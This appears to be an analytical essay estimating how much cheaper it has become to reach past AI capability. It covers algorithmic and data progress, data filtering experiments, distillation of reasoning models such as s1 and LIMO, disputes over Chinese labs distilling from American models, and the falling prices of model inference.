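In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei, who works at a leading developer, writes that each company regularly finds "compute multipliers", mostly small ones of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and very occasionally 10-fold. He cites a 2020 estimate from his former team at OpenAI that algorithms became 1.68 times as efficient each year. He says progress has probably sped up since then and guesses that "the number today is maybe ~4x/year". He treats reasoning training as a separate development.

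In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes finds Amodei's figure of a fourfold efficiency gain per year impossible to reconcile with the known innovations. Over the seven years that Amodei had worked on transformers, that rate would compound to about 16,000-fold, and Byrnes thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold. But Byrnes credits changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, with a gain of less than 10-fold.

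Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them cuts utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold multiplier, but an outsider would see more chips running at the same utilisation and attribute the whole increase to compute. Similarly, engineers may adapt their training method to a new chip that is faster at low-precision arithmetic. If they count the saving as algorithmic progress and an analyst also counts it as cheaper hardware, multiplying the two rates overstates the total.

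Byrnes, who admits to having no experience training language models, may be attacking a stronger claim than Amodei made. The best reply came from a commenter on the post, who argued that fourfold is a rate for 2025, not an average since 2018. If progress ran at 1.68-fold a year until 2020 and then sped up steadily to 4-fold by 2025, the total over seven years would be about 330-fold. Byrnes's own guess for nanochat, excluding hardware, is 100-fold over a similar period. On this reading, the two estimates differ by a factor of about three, not thirty or more.

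Byrnes answers that faster progress now would be surprising, because the easiest improvements were still available in 2020. But many more people now work on the problem. Another commenter lists 15 recent techniques that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, including the Muon optimiser, which the commenter credits with a gain of about 2-fold. A member of Gundlach's team replies that the paper covers only innovations up to 2023, so it can't show that progress since then has been slow. Some of Amodei's multipliers may also come from better training data, which *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* describes as far more important than most recent changes to algorithms.

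The 4-fold annual rate probably already includes cheaper chips. Amodei notes that the 1.68-fold estimate left out hardware and efficiency, and later in the essay he describes 4-fold a year as the historical fall in the "cost curve". If hardware contributes 1.3-fold a year, about 3-fold is left for algorithms and data. Multiplying 4 by another 1.3 would then count hardware twice, turning a 64-fold fall in cost over three years into a 141-fold one.

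## Experiments on training data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that analysts credit algorithms with gains that came mostly from better training text. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2. The two have practically the same design and training set-up, but Qwen3 does far better, and Millidge puts almost all of the gap down to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages with little filtering. Qwen3 learned from more text, including a great deal of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions close to what benchmarks test. (Millidge expects that Llama 2 knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that.)

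Millidge admits that the essay relies on experience and gives no detailed evidence. It suggests a test, which is to train an older and a newer model recipe on both an older and a newer dataset, using the same compute each time. Patel and Han published a test of this kind on small models in September 2026. Six years of better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold, but the two together cut it only about 15-fold.

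### From web pages to training text

Most open datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested the steps that turn those pages into training text. They trained over 70 models of 1.71 billion parameters, each on 28 or 350 billion tokens (about 3 × 10²⁰ or 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP). The models in each comparison differed only in their data.

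The first step is extracting the text from web pages. Common Crawl's ready-made text files are full of menus and other boilerplate, and training on the main text extracted from the original pages produced a clearly better model. Basic filters that removed adult sites, foreign-language text and repetitive text improved the model again and left 36 trillion tokens.

Removing near-copies of text from training data is meant to save compute by avoiding repetition. Penedo and colleagues found that this worked better within each of 96 snapshots of the web than across all of them. Removing copies across all snapshots left 4 trillion tokens and brought hardly any improvement, while removing them within each snapshot left 20 trillion. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that survived removal across all snapshots was worse for training than the 90% removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords.

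The next step is to filter pages with a classifier, a small program that learns from examples how to score them. FineWeb-Edu consists of the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), that classifier learned from ratings by Llama 3 70B, so the choice of pages already depends partly on a stronger model.

DataComp-LM (2024) is a testbed for comparing such filters. It supplies 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, standard training code and 53 tests, for models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters. DataComp-LM found that filtering with a trained model was key to a good dataset. The best filter was a simple classifier that favours text resembling Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and a collection of instructions with answers. It beat more elaborate methods, including asking a language model to grade each page.

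*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, trained over 500 models on compute budgets of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and fitted scaling laws for each dataset. Its method ranks pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks and keeps the top 10%. This cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance 4.7-fold compared with text that had only basic cleaning, and 1.8-fold compared with DataComp-LM's filtered dataset. DataComp-LM's classifier alone therefore cut compute about 2.6-fold (and about 1.9-fold on a second collection of web text).

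Developers can also combine datasets. *SmolLM2* compared models trained on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu or DataComp-LM's dataset. FineWeb-Edu did better on exam-style tests and DataComp-LM's dataset did better on common-sense tests. A 60/40 mix of the two nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on the exam-style tests. Finding a good mix takes many trial runs. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, 2025) released models of 14 sizes trained on 25 datasets to measure how well small trials predict the best dataset for a larger model.

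### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han chose one published model recipe (the network design, optimiser and training settings) and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets run from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training text with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection.

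They trained a model for each of the 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and measured how scores rise with compute at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they varied the model's size to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. The score was the average on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Loss would have been less noisy, but it favours whichever dataset most resembles the test text.

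To calculate a gain, they found the least compute with which the newer version reached the older version's score.

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total fall in compute | Yearly fall (one standard deviation either side) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold (1.45–1.57) |
| Model recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold (1.19–1.29) |
| Both | about 15-fold (calculated) | 1.57-fold (1.49–1.65) |

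The gain from data seems to come more from better text than from extra text. With 10¹⁹ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, a model would train on about 5.8 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was large enough to train it without repeating text.

Results for individual years are less reliable. The Pile, a varied dataset that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because such text helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions. The recipe for GPT-NeoX did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget.

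The joint rate of 1.57-fold a year is about half of Ho and colleagues' 3-fold. Patel and Han explain the gap by saying that their runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale, and that they didn't test better tokenizers, synthetic text or text from human experts. At $2 per chip-hour and a third of an H100's peak speed, their largest runs would cost about $17 each.

### The overlap between data and recipes

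The joint gain from data and recipes is about 15-fold, or 11- to 20-fold allowing for one standard deviation. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, but independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold. Even the low ends of the two separate estimates multiply to 26-fold.

Their evidence for independence is that adding one effect for each recipe to one for each dataset accounts for 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. This is a weak test, because such a sum can fit well even when a recipe's benefit depends on the data. Suppose the old recipe scores 30 with old data and 42 with new data, and the new recipe scores 35 and 44. The new recipe adds five points with old data but only two with new data, yet a sum of the two effects would account for 98% of the variation in these four scores.

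The gains from data and recipes overlap heavily if each was measured with the 2019 version of the other. After the 12-fold gain from newer data, the newer recipe multiplies the total by only 1.25. After the 3.7-fold gain from the recipe, the newer data multiplies it by about 4. Averaging the two orders, as Ho and colleagues did with Shapley values, gives about 7-fold for data and about 2.1-fold for recipes. Data still contributes much more, but multiplying the 12-fold gain by another study's estimate of algorithmic progress would exaggerate the total.

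New data and new recipes may partly fix the same weaknesses. Scale could also explain some of the shortfall, because new recipes may help less in small runs, and the newest combination needs only about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the 2019 score. Measurement error probably contributes too. Patel and Han tuned few settings, and they expect the true uncertainty for the recipes to be larger than their reported intervals.

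Gundlach accepts only part of Millidge's argument, and attributes only a factor of 2 to 4 of the saving in the GPT-2 replications to the quality of the text, after allowing for less repetition and better-balanced models. Patel and Han's experiment largely removes those two complications and still shows a 12-fold gain with the old recipe, though the gain with the new recipe is 4-fold, which is at the top of Gundlach's range.

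The disagreement also depends on how one measures capability. Gundlach is more sympathetic to Millidge's claim on specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Ho and colleagues' fit instead measures how well models predict a few kinds of ordinary text, where training on exam-like questions would help little.

### Less filtering for larger models

Small models have little capacity to spare, so poor text costs them more. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the best policy at 10²⁰ FLOP was to keep only the top 3% of the text. At 10²³ FLOP the scaling laws favour keeping 30%. The study summarises the trend as

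percentage of text to keep ≈ 0.00004 × C^0.25

where C is the training compute in FLOP. The formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used for Llama 3.1-405B. That is far beyond the runs behind the formula, and the study warns that the trend may bend before then.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering helps when compute is plentiful. They took random samples of raw Common Crawl, applied standard filters, and trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on both the raw and filtered versions, repeating the text as often as needed. On a sample of 670 million tokens, the raw text gave a lower loss than any of the five filtered versions once models had at least 330 million parameters and were trained for long enough. Larger models could even learn from pages with their words in random order, perhaps because words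 such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

For the full 240 trillion tokens, they project that raw text would beat text passed through a standard set of filters at around 10³⁰ FLOP. This is about 2,000 times the compute used for Grok 4, so filtering should remain worthwhile for any follower in the next few years. The projection extrapolates by a factor of 24,000 from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

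The saving is harder to predict for larger compute budgets. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models, which would make their 12-fold gain a poor guide to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Gundlach sees signs in FineWeb's results that gains from better data shrink and then grow again as training continues. Nobody has published an experiment at 10²⁴ FLOP that tests both old and new recipes on both old and new data.

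Heavy filtering also leaves less text to train on. Mohri and colleagues put DataComp-LM's filtered dataset at about 3.8 trillion tokens, and cite evidence that repeating text brings diminishing returns after about four passes. At 20 tokens per parameter, 3.8 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 190 billion parameters, which takes 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Four passes over the same text would be enough for a training run of about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A follower who wants to match GPT-3 or Chinchilla therefore has plenty of filtered text. It is scarce for developers near the frontier, and for those who train small models for unusually long to make them cheap to run.

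### Gains that depend on the test

The 4.7-fold saving in the Apple study is an average of very different results. On the second collection of web text, the saving was 10.4-fold for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8-fold for WinoGrande, the test of ambiguous sentences. Facts about science are concentrated in certain pages that a filter can find, while a model can learn ordinary language skill from nearly any text.

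Choosing data to suit one set of tests can make a model worse at others. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens scored 66.5% on ten target benchmarks when their training text was chosen to resemble those benchmarks, and 64.8% when it came from DataComp-LM's dataset. On 39 other benchmarks, they scored 44.2% and 46.3% respectively. The selection method used only practice questions, and removing test questions from the training text made almost no difference, so memorized test questions don't explain the gains.

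Patel and Han's figures have the same limitation. Patel and Han expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different numbers, and that different kinds of data would raise the scores. A follower who needs a model for one purpose can count a saving on relevant tests as real. But if the follower wants to match an older model in general, the saving measured on a few popular benchmarks is probably too high.

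### Synthetic text

Developers can also have a model write some of the training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes Nemotron-CC, a web dataset in which 1.9 trillion of 6.3 trillion tokens are pages that a model rephrased. The model rewrote the worst pages once and the best pages in five styles, which raised the share of good material. Models trained on this dataset without further filtering averaged 64.9% on the ten benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for ordinary web text with basic cleaning. Rephrasing may not be the only reason for the higher score, since the datasets also differ in how their builders removed duplicates. The researchers couldn't check Nemotron-CC for test questions that the model had reworded.

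Microsoft trained its small phi models largely on textbook-style text generated by larger models. Millidge cites them as evidence of how much a model of fixed size and training compute can improve. But a phi model's own training compute doesn't include the compute used by the larger models, and the same problem applies to distillation.

Writing synthetic training data can take a lot of compute. If a 10-billion-parameter model wrote Nemotron-CC's synthetic text, it used about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, not counting the compute needed to read the original pages. For comparison, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 5.9 × 10²² FLOP. Anyone who downloads the finished dataset can use it without spending the compute to write it.

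Synthetic text may not fully replace human text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that synthetic text is often less effective for training, and that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture with some human text. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic text, and consider how useful it is for extending a limited supply of web text an important open question.

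### Free datasets and paid experts

Anyone can get the savings from filtering by training on a public dataset that has already been filtered. The experiments behind FineWeb took about 80,000 H100-hours, or $160,000 at $2 an hour, and other developers can download the dataset for free. Penedo and colleagues point out that leading developers often keep their filtering methods secret. Some of the measured progress among open models may therefore come from the publication of methods that leading companies already used.

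Filtering can't supply skills that people rarely write down on the web, so developers increasingly pay for data. Forethought reports that OpenAI has paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples, and that the data company Scale AI has moved from crowd workers to qualified experts. Other companies build training environments, where a model practises tasks such as recreating real software and gets a reward for success.

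Millidge estimated in 2025 that Scale AI and its competitor Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. Those developers spend more than that on computing, and Millidge had too little data to be sure how fast the revenue was growing. But figures for training compute don't include this spending on data, and cheaper chips don't reduce it.

If a follower buys 50,000 worked examples from experts at $100 each, the $5 million bill adds about 40% to the $12 million that computing for a run like DeepSeek-V3's might cost. If the computing cost later falls to $1.2 million, the examples will cost about four times as much as the computing, unless someone publishes a similar set or the follower gets the answers from a stronger model.

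## Distillation and fine-tuning as cheaper routes to past capability

A follower can avoid paying experts to write training answers by having a stronger AI model write them. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions used 1,000 such answers to fine-tune an ordinary language model into s1, which beat OpenAI's o1-preview at competition maths. The fine-tuning took about seven chip-hours, or $14 at $2 an hour. That excludes the cost of the stronger model and of the model they started with, which Alibaba had probably used about $6 million worth of computing to train.

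### Three ways to learn from a teacher

In the original form of distillation, the smaller model (the student) learns to match the teacher's probabilities. If a training text reads "The weather in April is usually mild", the student learns from the text alone only that the word after "usually" was "mild". The teacher might give 30% to "mild", 25% to "wet" and 15% to "cool". With these probabilities, the student learns from one sentence what it would otherwise need many similar sentences to learn.

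Producing this extra information takes compute, because the teacher has to process the text too. Ordinary training of a student with N parameters takes 6N FLOP per token. A teacher ten times as large adds 2 × 10N, which brings the total to 26N. With a teacher of that size, the method saves compute only if the student needs less than about a quarter as many tokens, or if the developer stores the teacher's probabilities and reuses them for several students.

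An early example is DistilBERT, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2019. Training it took about 3% of the compute that Google had used for BERT, a language model from 2018, and it kept about 97% of BERT's performance on a standard set of language tests. Hugging Face needed BERT to train DistilBERT this way, and the 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT.

Companies that sell access to their models don't expose the information this method needs, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post by Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3. Outsiders therefore train on the teacher's written answers. The gain comes from what the answers contain, since each token carries no more information than a token in any other text. A teacher can write out every step of a solution, including checks and corrections that people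 usually leave out, and nearly every token relates to the task.

A student can also write its own attempts and have the teacher score each token. The student then trains on the mistakes it actually makes, which it would rarely see in the teacher's answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a 5,000-token attempt may earn a single mark of right or wrong, while a teacher can give feedback on every token. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) notes that the usual version of this method pushes the student towards the teacher's choices unconditionally, so the student can also learn the teacher's errors.

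### Reasoning models for a few hundred dollars

Several teams made cheap reasoning models in 2025, and the best-known ones all started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) describes a Stanford model trained on answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. *Sky-T1* (2025), from Berkeley's NovaSky team, advertises a training cost of $450. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) used only 817 training examples, with solutions from people and several models, including DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek itself fine-tuned models smaller than R1 on about 800,000 examples.

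| Model | Examples | Chip-hours | Cost | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (before) | none | none | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 7 | $14 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| LIMO | 817 | probably under 100 | probably under $200 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 152 | $450 | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | about 1,200 per pass | about $2,400 per pass | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
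| o1-preview (for comparison) | – | – | – | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

The costs assume $2 per chip-hour, except for Sky-T1. NovaSky trained it for 19 hours on eight H100s, so $450 implies about $3 per chip-hour. The hours for LIMO and the DeepSeek model are estimates based on the speed of s1's training. (DeepSeek's examples add up to about 4 billion tokens.)

The AIME scores are noisy because the 2024 competition had only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Three of the teams measured the same Qwen model before fine-tuning and got 16.5%, 16.7% and 26.7%. Muennighoff and colleagues report a score of 72.6% for DeepSeek's 32B student in one table and 58.3% in another.

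Part of s1's score also comes from extra computation when the model is used. When s1 was about to end its reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue, which raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%.

Larger sets of examples have become common. The RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* lists about 10 million tokens for Stanford's Alpaca in 2023 and 10 billion for OpenThoughts 3 in 2025. Even so, one pass over 10 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $3,000 on H100s running at a third of their peak speed.

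Reports on well-known cases from 2026 give less detail about cost. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling independently, then used text from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning. Olmo 3's developers relied partly on distillation, and Interconnects reports that generating synthetic data for the model took "millions of GPU hours". DeepSeek reported a comparable number of chip-hours for all of V3's training, although the chips differ.

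### What the headline prices leave out

The prices exclude the work of finding good examples. Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini answer 59,000 questions, using an average of 3,600 tokens of reasoning on each, and then selected 1,000 for training. Training on the selected set gave an AIME score of 50.0%, compared with 36.7% for 1,000 randomly chosen questions. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% but took 394 chip-hours.

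Selecting LIMO's training problems probably took more compute than training on them. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and used a 7-billion-parameter model to remove the easy ones. If that model made one 1,000-token attempt at each of ten million problems, it used 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 30 times as much as s1's fine-tuning. Stronger models then attempted the remaining problems repeatedly.

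The base model is a far larger omission, as s1.1 shows. This second version of s1 used the same 1,000 questions and the same training method, but with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Its cost depends on what one counts:

- **The last step only.** Five passes over about 4.7 million tokens, for a model with 32 billion parameters, take roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At s1's measured speed this costs $14.
- **With the base model.** If Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B on 18 trillion tokens, as it did the 72B version, that took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and a third of peak speed, the total is about $5.9 million.
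- **With a share of the teacher.** Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including its base model. Adding a tenth of that brings the total to 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $6.6 million. Adding all of it gives 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and $12.6 million.

Someone who can download Qwen and R1 for free pays only for the last step, so their cost is $14. For a country or company that has to build everything itself, the full $12.6 million is closer. No single way of assigning a share of the teacher model's cost to a student model suits every purpose, because the teacher's developer has already spent the money and any number of students can be trained on its answers.

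Estimates of progress can go badly wrong if they use only the last step. On MATH-500, s1.1 scored 94.4%, almost the same as OpenAI's o1 at 94.8%. Epoch AI makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1. The fall in compute would then be about nine-million-fold for the last step alone, 11-fold with the base model and 5-fold with the whole teacher. (The match holds only for this test, since o1 did much better on GPQA Diamond.)

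### What students learn and what they miss

Early attempts at imitation copied a teacher model's style more than its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the training data covered poorly, the fine-tuned models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that starting from a better base model would help more than training on additional ChatGPT answers.

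The reasoning models of 2025 show that training on a small set of examples can bring real gains. LIMO's training examples contained no Chinese, yet its score on problems from a Chinese maths competition rose from 27.3% to 75.4%. Its score on GPQA Diamond's science questions rose from 48.0% to 66.7%. Since 2023, base models had been trained on much more maths, and teacher models had begun writing out long chains of reasoning for student models to learn from.

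These results also support the earlier conclusion about base models. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B, an older model with the same design and size but weaker training data, on the same 817 examples. It reached 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. The examples seem to bring out an ability the model already has from pre-training, so a builder without access to a strong base model can't get the same result for $14.

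More examples don't help if they are poor. Fine-tuning on 100,000 maths problems from a public collection lowered the newer Qwen model's AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%. Ye and colleagues blame the drop on solutions that nobody had checked for quality. Training can still work when many of the final answers are wrong. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in s1's training set correct, but the student still learned from how the teacher worked through the problems.

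The gap between s1 and s1.1 was wider on AIME 2025, which came out after s1, than on AIME 2024. Without forced thinking, s1 fell from 50.0% on the 2024 problems to 26.7% on the 2025 problems. s1.1 fell only from 56.7% to 50.0%, and R1 from 79.8% to 70.0%. Each exam has 30 problems, so even a large drop is only a few answers, but the comparison suggests that the choice of teacher affects how well a student's skill carries over to new problems.

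A student model's size limits how much it can learn from its teacher. The next table lists DeepSeek's student models and the estimated compute used to train their base models, assuming 18 trillion training tokens for each. The two smallest students started from base models with extra maths training, and the estimates exclude the compute for that training.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Compute, including base | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
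|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 4 × 10²⁴ | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Including the compute for its base model, the 32B student took almost as much compute to train as R1, and it was less capable. The saving is much larger compared with models of the same family that had no such teacher. The 1.5B student scored about the same on MATH-500 as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with about a twentieth of the pre-training compute. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest student to match that model was the 7B, which reduced pre-training compute by a factor of only 4.6. Science questions require more stored knowledge, and a small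 student has less room for it.

Someone who needs one narrow skill can therefore save far more than someone who wants to match an older model's general ability. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the teacher's broad set of abilities. It also warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks.

### Why the frontier doesn't rise with it

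A perfectly distilled student model gives the same probabilities as its teacher. To outperform the teacher, it needs another source of information, such as problems with checkable answers, new data or its own trial and error. A developer training the most capable model yet has no stronger teacher to copy.

Student models sometimes outperform their teachers. Interconnects notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from internal versions of Opus. To help a student surpass its teacher, developers can keep only the teacher's best answers, combine several teachers and add reinforcement learning. A leading developer can also use a model too expensive to sell to generate training data for the next one. In such cases distillation contributes to progress at the frontier, but the developer still has to pay for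 the strong teacher and for the further training that takes the student past it.

A developer that trains on a leading model's answers also has to wait for that model to be released. If the training then takes three months, the leading developer has three more months to improve. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, with a gap of about 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index.

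### How much followers owe to distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says distillation is generally legitimate, but claims competitors can use it to gain powerful capabilities at a fraction of the usual time and cost.

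The accusations grew over the year. In September, several US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. OpenAI similarly accused Moonshot at the end of that month, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims groundless and said distillation was a common practice, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

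None of this establishes how much the followers gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The accusers also compete with the accused or want tighter controls on them. Just Security, a website on law and security, considers it clear that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". That is probably true, but copying could account for a tenth of the gains or most of them.

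The exchanges contained enough text to matter for training. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly for MiniMax. Olmo 3's comparable fine-tuning set had 20 billion. Training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on 400 billion tokens would take about 9 × 10²² FLOP, under 3% of V3's pre-training compute, so a follower could easily train on all of it.

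Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to noticeably affect its next model. That doesn't follow from the number alone, since Sky-T1 needed only 17,000 examples and s1 only 1,000. But those projects taught reasoning to a model that had little of it, while DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI estimates the benefit more directly, concluding that distillation probably reduces the compute followers need several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but not tenfold. It cites Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI also cites the finding that people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini model may have several times fewer parameters.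 Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy. Fewer tokens and fewer parameters also don't translate directly into the same saving in training compute.

Sceptics think even this overstates the role of distillation. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), on Beren Millidge's blog, accepts that distillation is an efficient way to start training a model to reason, but argues that Chinese developers would not slow down much without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would set them back temporarily and hurt independent companies most, because large technology firms have their own data.

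The best argument for doubting that distillation is a cheaper route to past capability is that reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of a model's final performance. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the compute, and another model's answers can't replace that work. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, describes a teacher model's answers as the start of a long process, useful mainly when a developer enters a new field. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues found the same when answers from Claude 3.7 produced a worse student than answers from R1.

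The sceptics are probably right about developers that can already do large-scale reinforcement learning, but their argument applies less to small builders. A university or company that only wants to match the capability of a few years ago can skip much of the trial and error. Many in Chinese industry already seem to do this. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed over 300 Chinese documents and found widespread use of American models to train smaller ones for selected skills. According to the same review, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

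Losing access to teacher models would be a good test of how much followers depend on them. Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the amount of data others collect from Claude by around 90–99%, according to IBTimes UK. But anonymous sources cited in October 2026 claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and relied heavily on it for their latest models. No published evidence confirms this. If the claim is true, the followers never had to manage without a strong teacher, so their continued progress is weak evidence of how well they could.

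## What the falling price of using models says about training cost

People often cite the falling price of using AI models as if it measured the cost of training them. Prices are public, while most training budgets aren't. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports a much-quoted finding from Stanford's AI Index for 2025 that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is a fall of over 280-fold, or about 19-fold a year.

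But customers pay for running the model, and the price of a task depends on four things:

price per task = tokens per task × FLOP per token ÷ FLOP per dollar × markup

The markup is the price divided by the cost of running the model. Training cost affects the price only through the markup, as one of the expenses the seller hopes to recover, and the amount needed per token depends on how much customers use the model. To recover a $6 million training run, the seller needs $0.40 per million tokens above running cost if customers buy 15 trillion tokens, and $0.04 if they buy 150 trillion. The price of using a model can therefore fall just because more people use it.

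### The cheapest way to reach a score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives the largest recent estimate. It covers five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the OTIS Mock AIME, FrontierMath and two sets of game puzzles. For each score, it identifies the cheapest model that could reach that score at each date, counting both the tokens used and the price per token. The price of a given score fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster on maths (50–52% a quarter) than on games (39–43%).

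Roodman and Bye (2026) give a more extreme example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for $0.0004. This 725-fold fall is about 80-fold a year, which is far from typical. They date o3 to 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released o3-mini, but the full o3 came out in April. The 75% score is adjusted for guessing and corresponds to 81.25% of answers correct, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

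How fast the price falls depends heavily on the level of capability. Epoch AI had earlier found that the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. In the newer data, the decline also slows with time, from 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score (75-fold a year) to 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year).

Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of capability can briefly charge a premium, which competition then removes. As Pplware notes, they didn't test this explanation, and the slowdown appears on only three of the five benchmarks. If the explanation is right, part of the early fall in price came from lower profits rather than greater efficiency. Either way, someone who wants to match a model from two or three years ago should compare their costs with the later rate, since the early fall has already happened.

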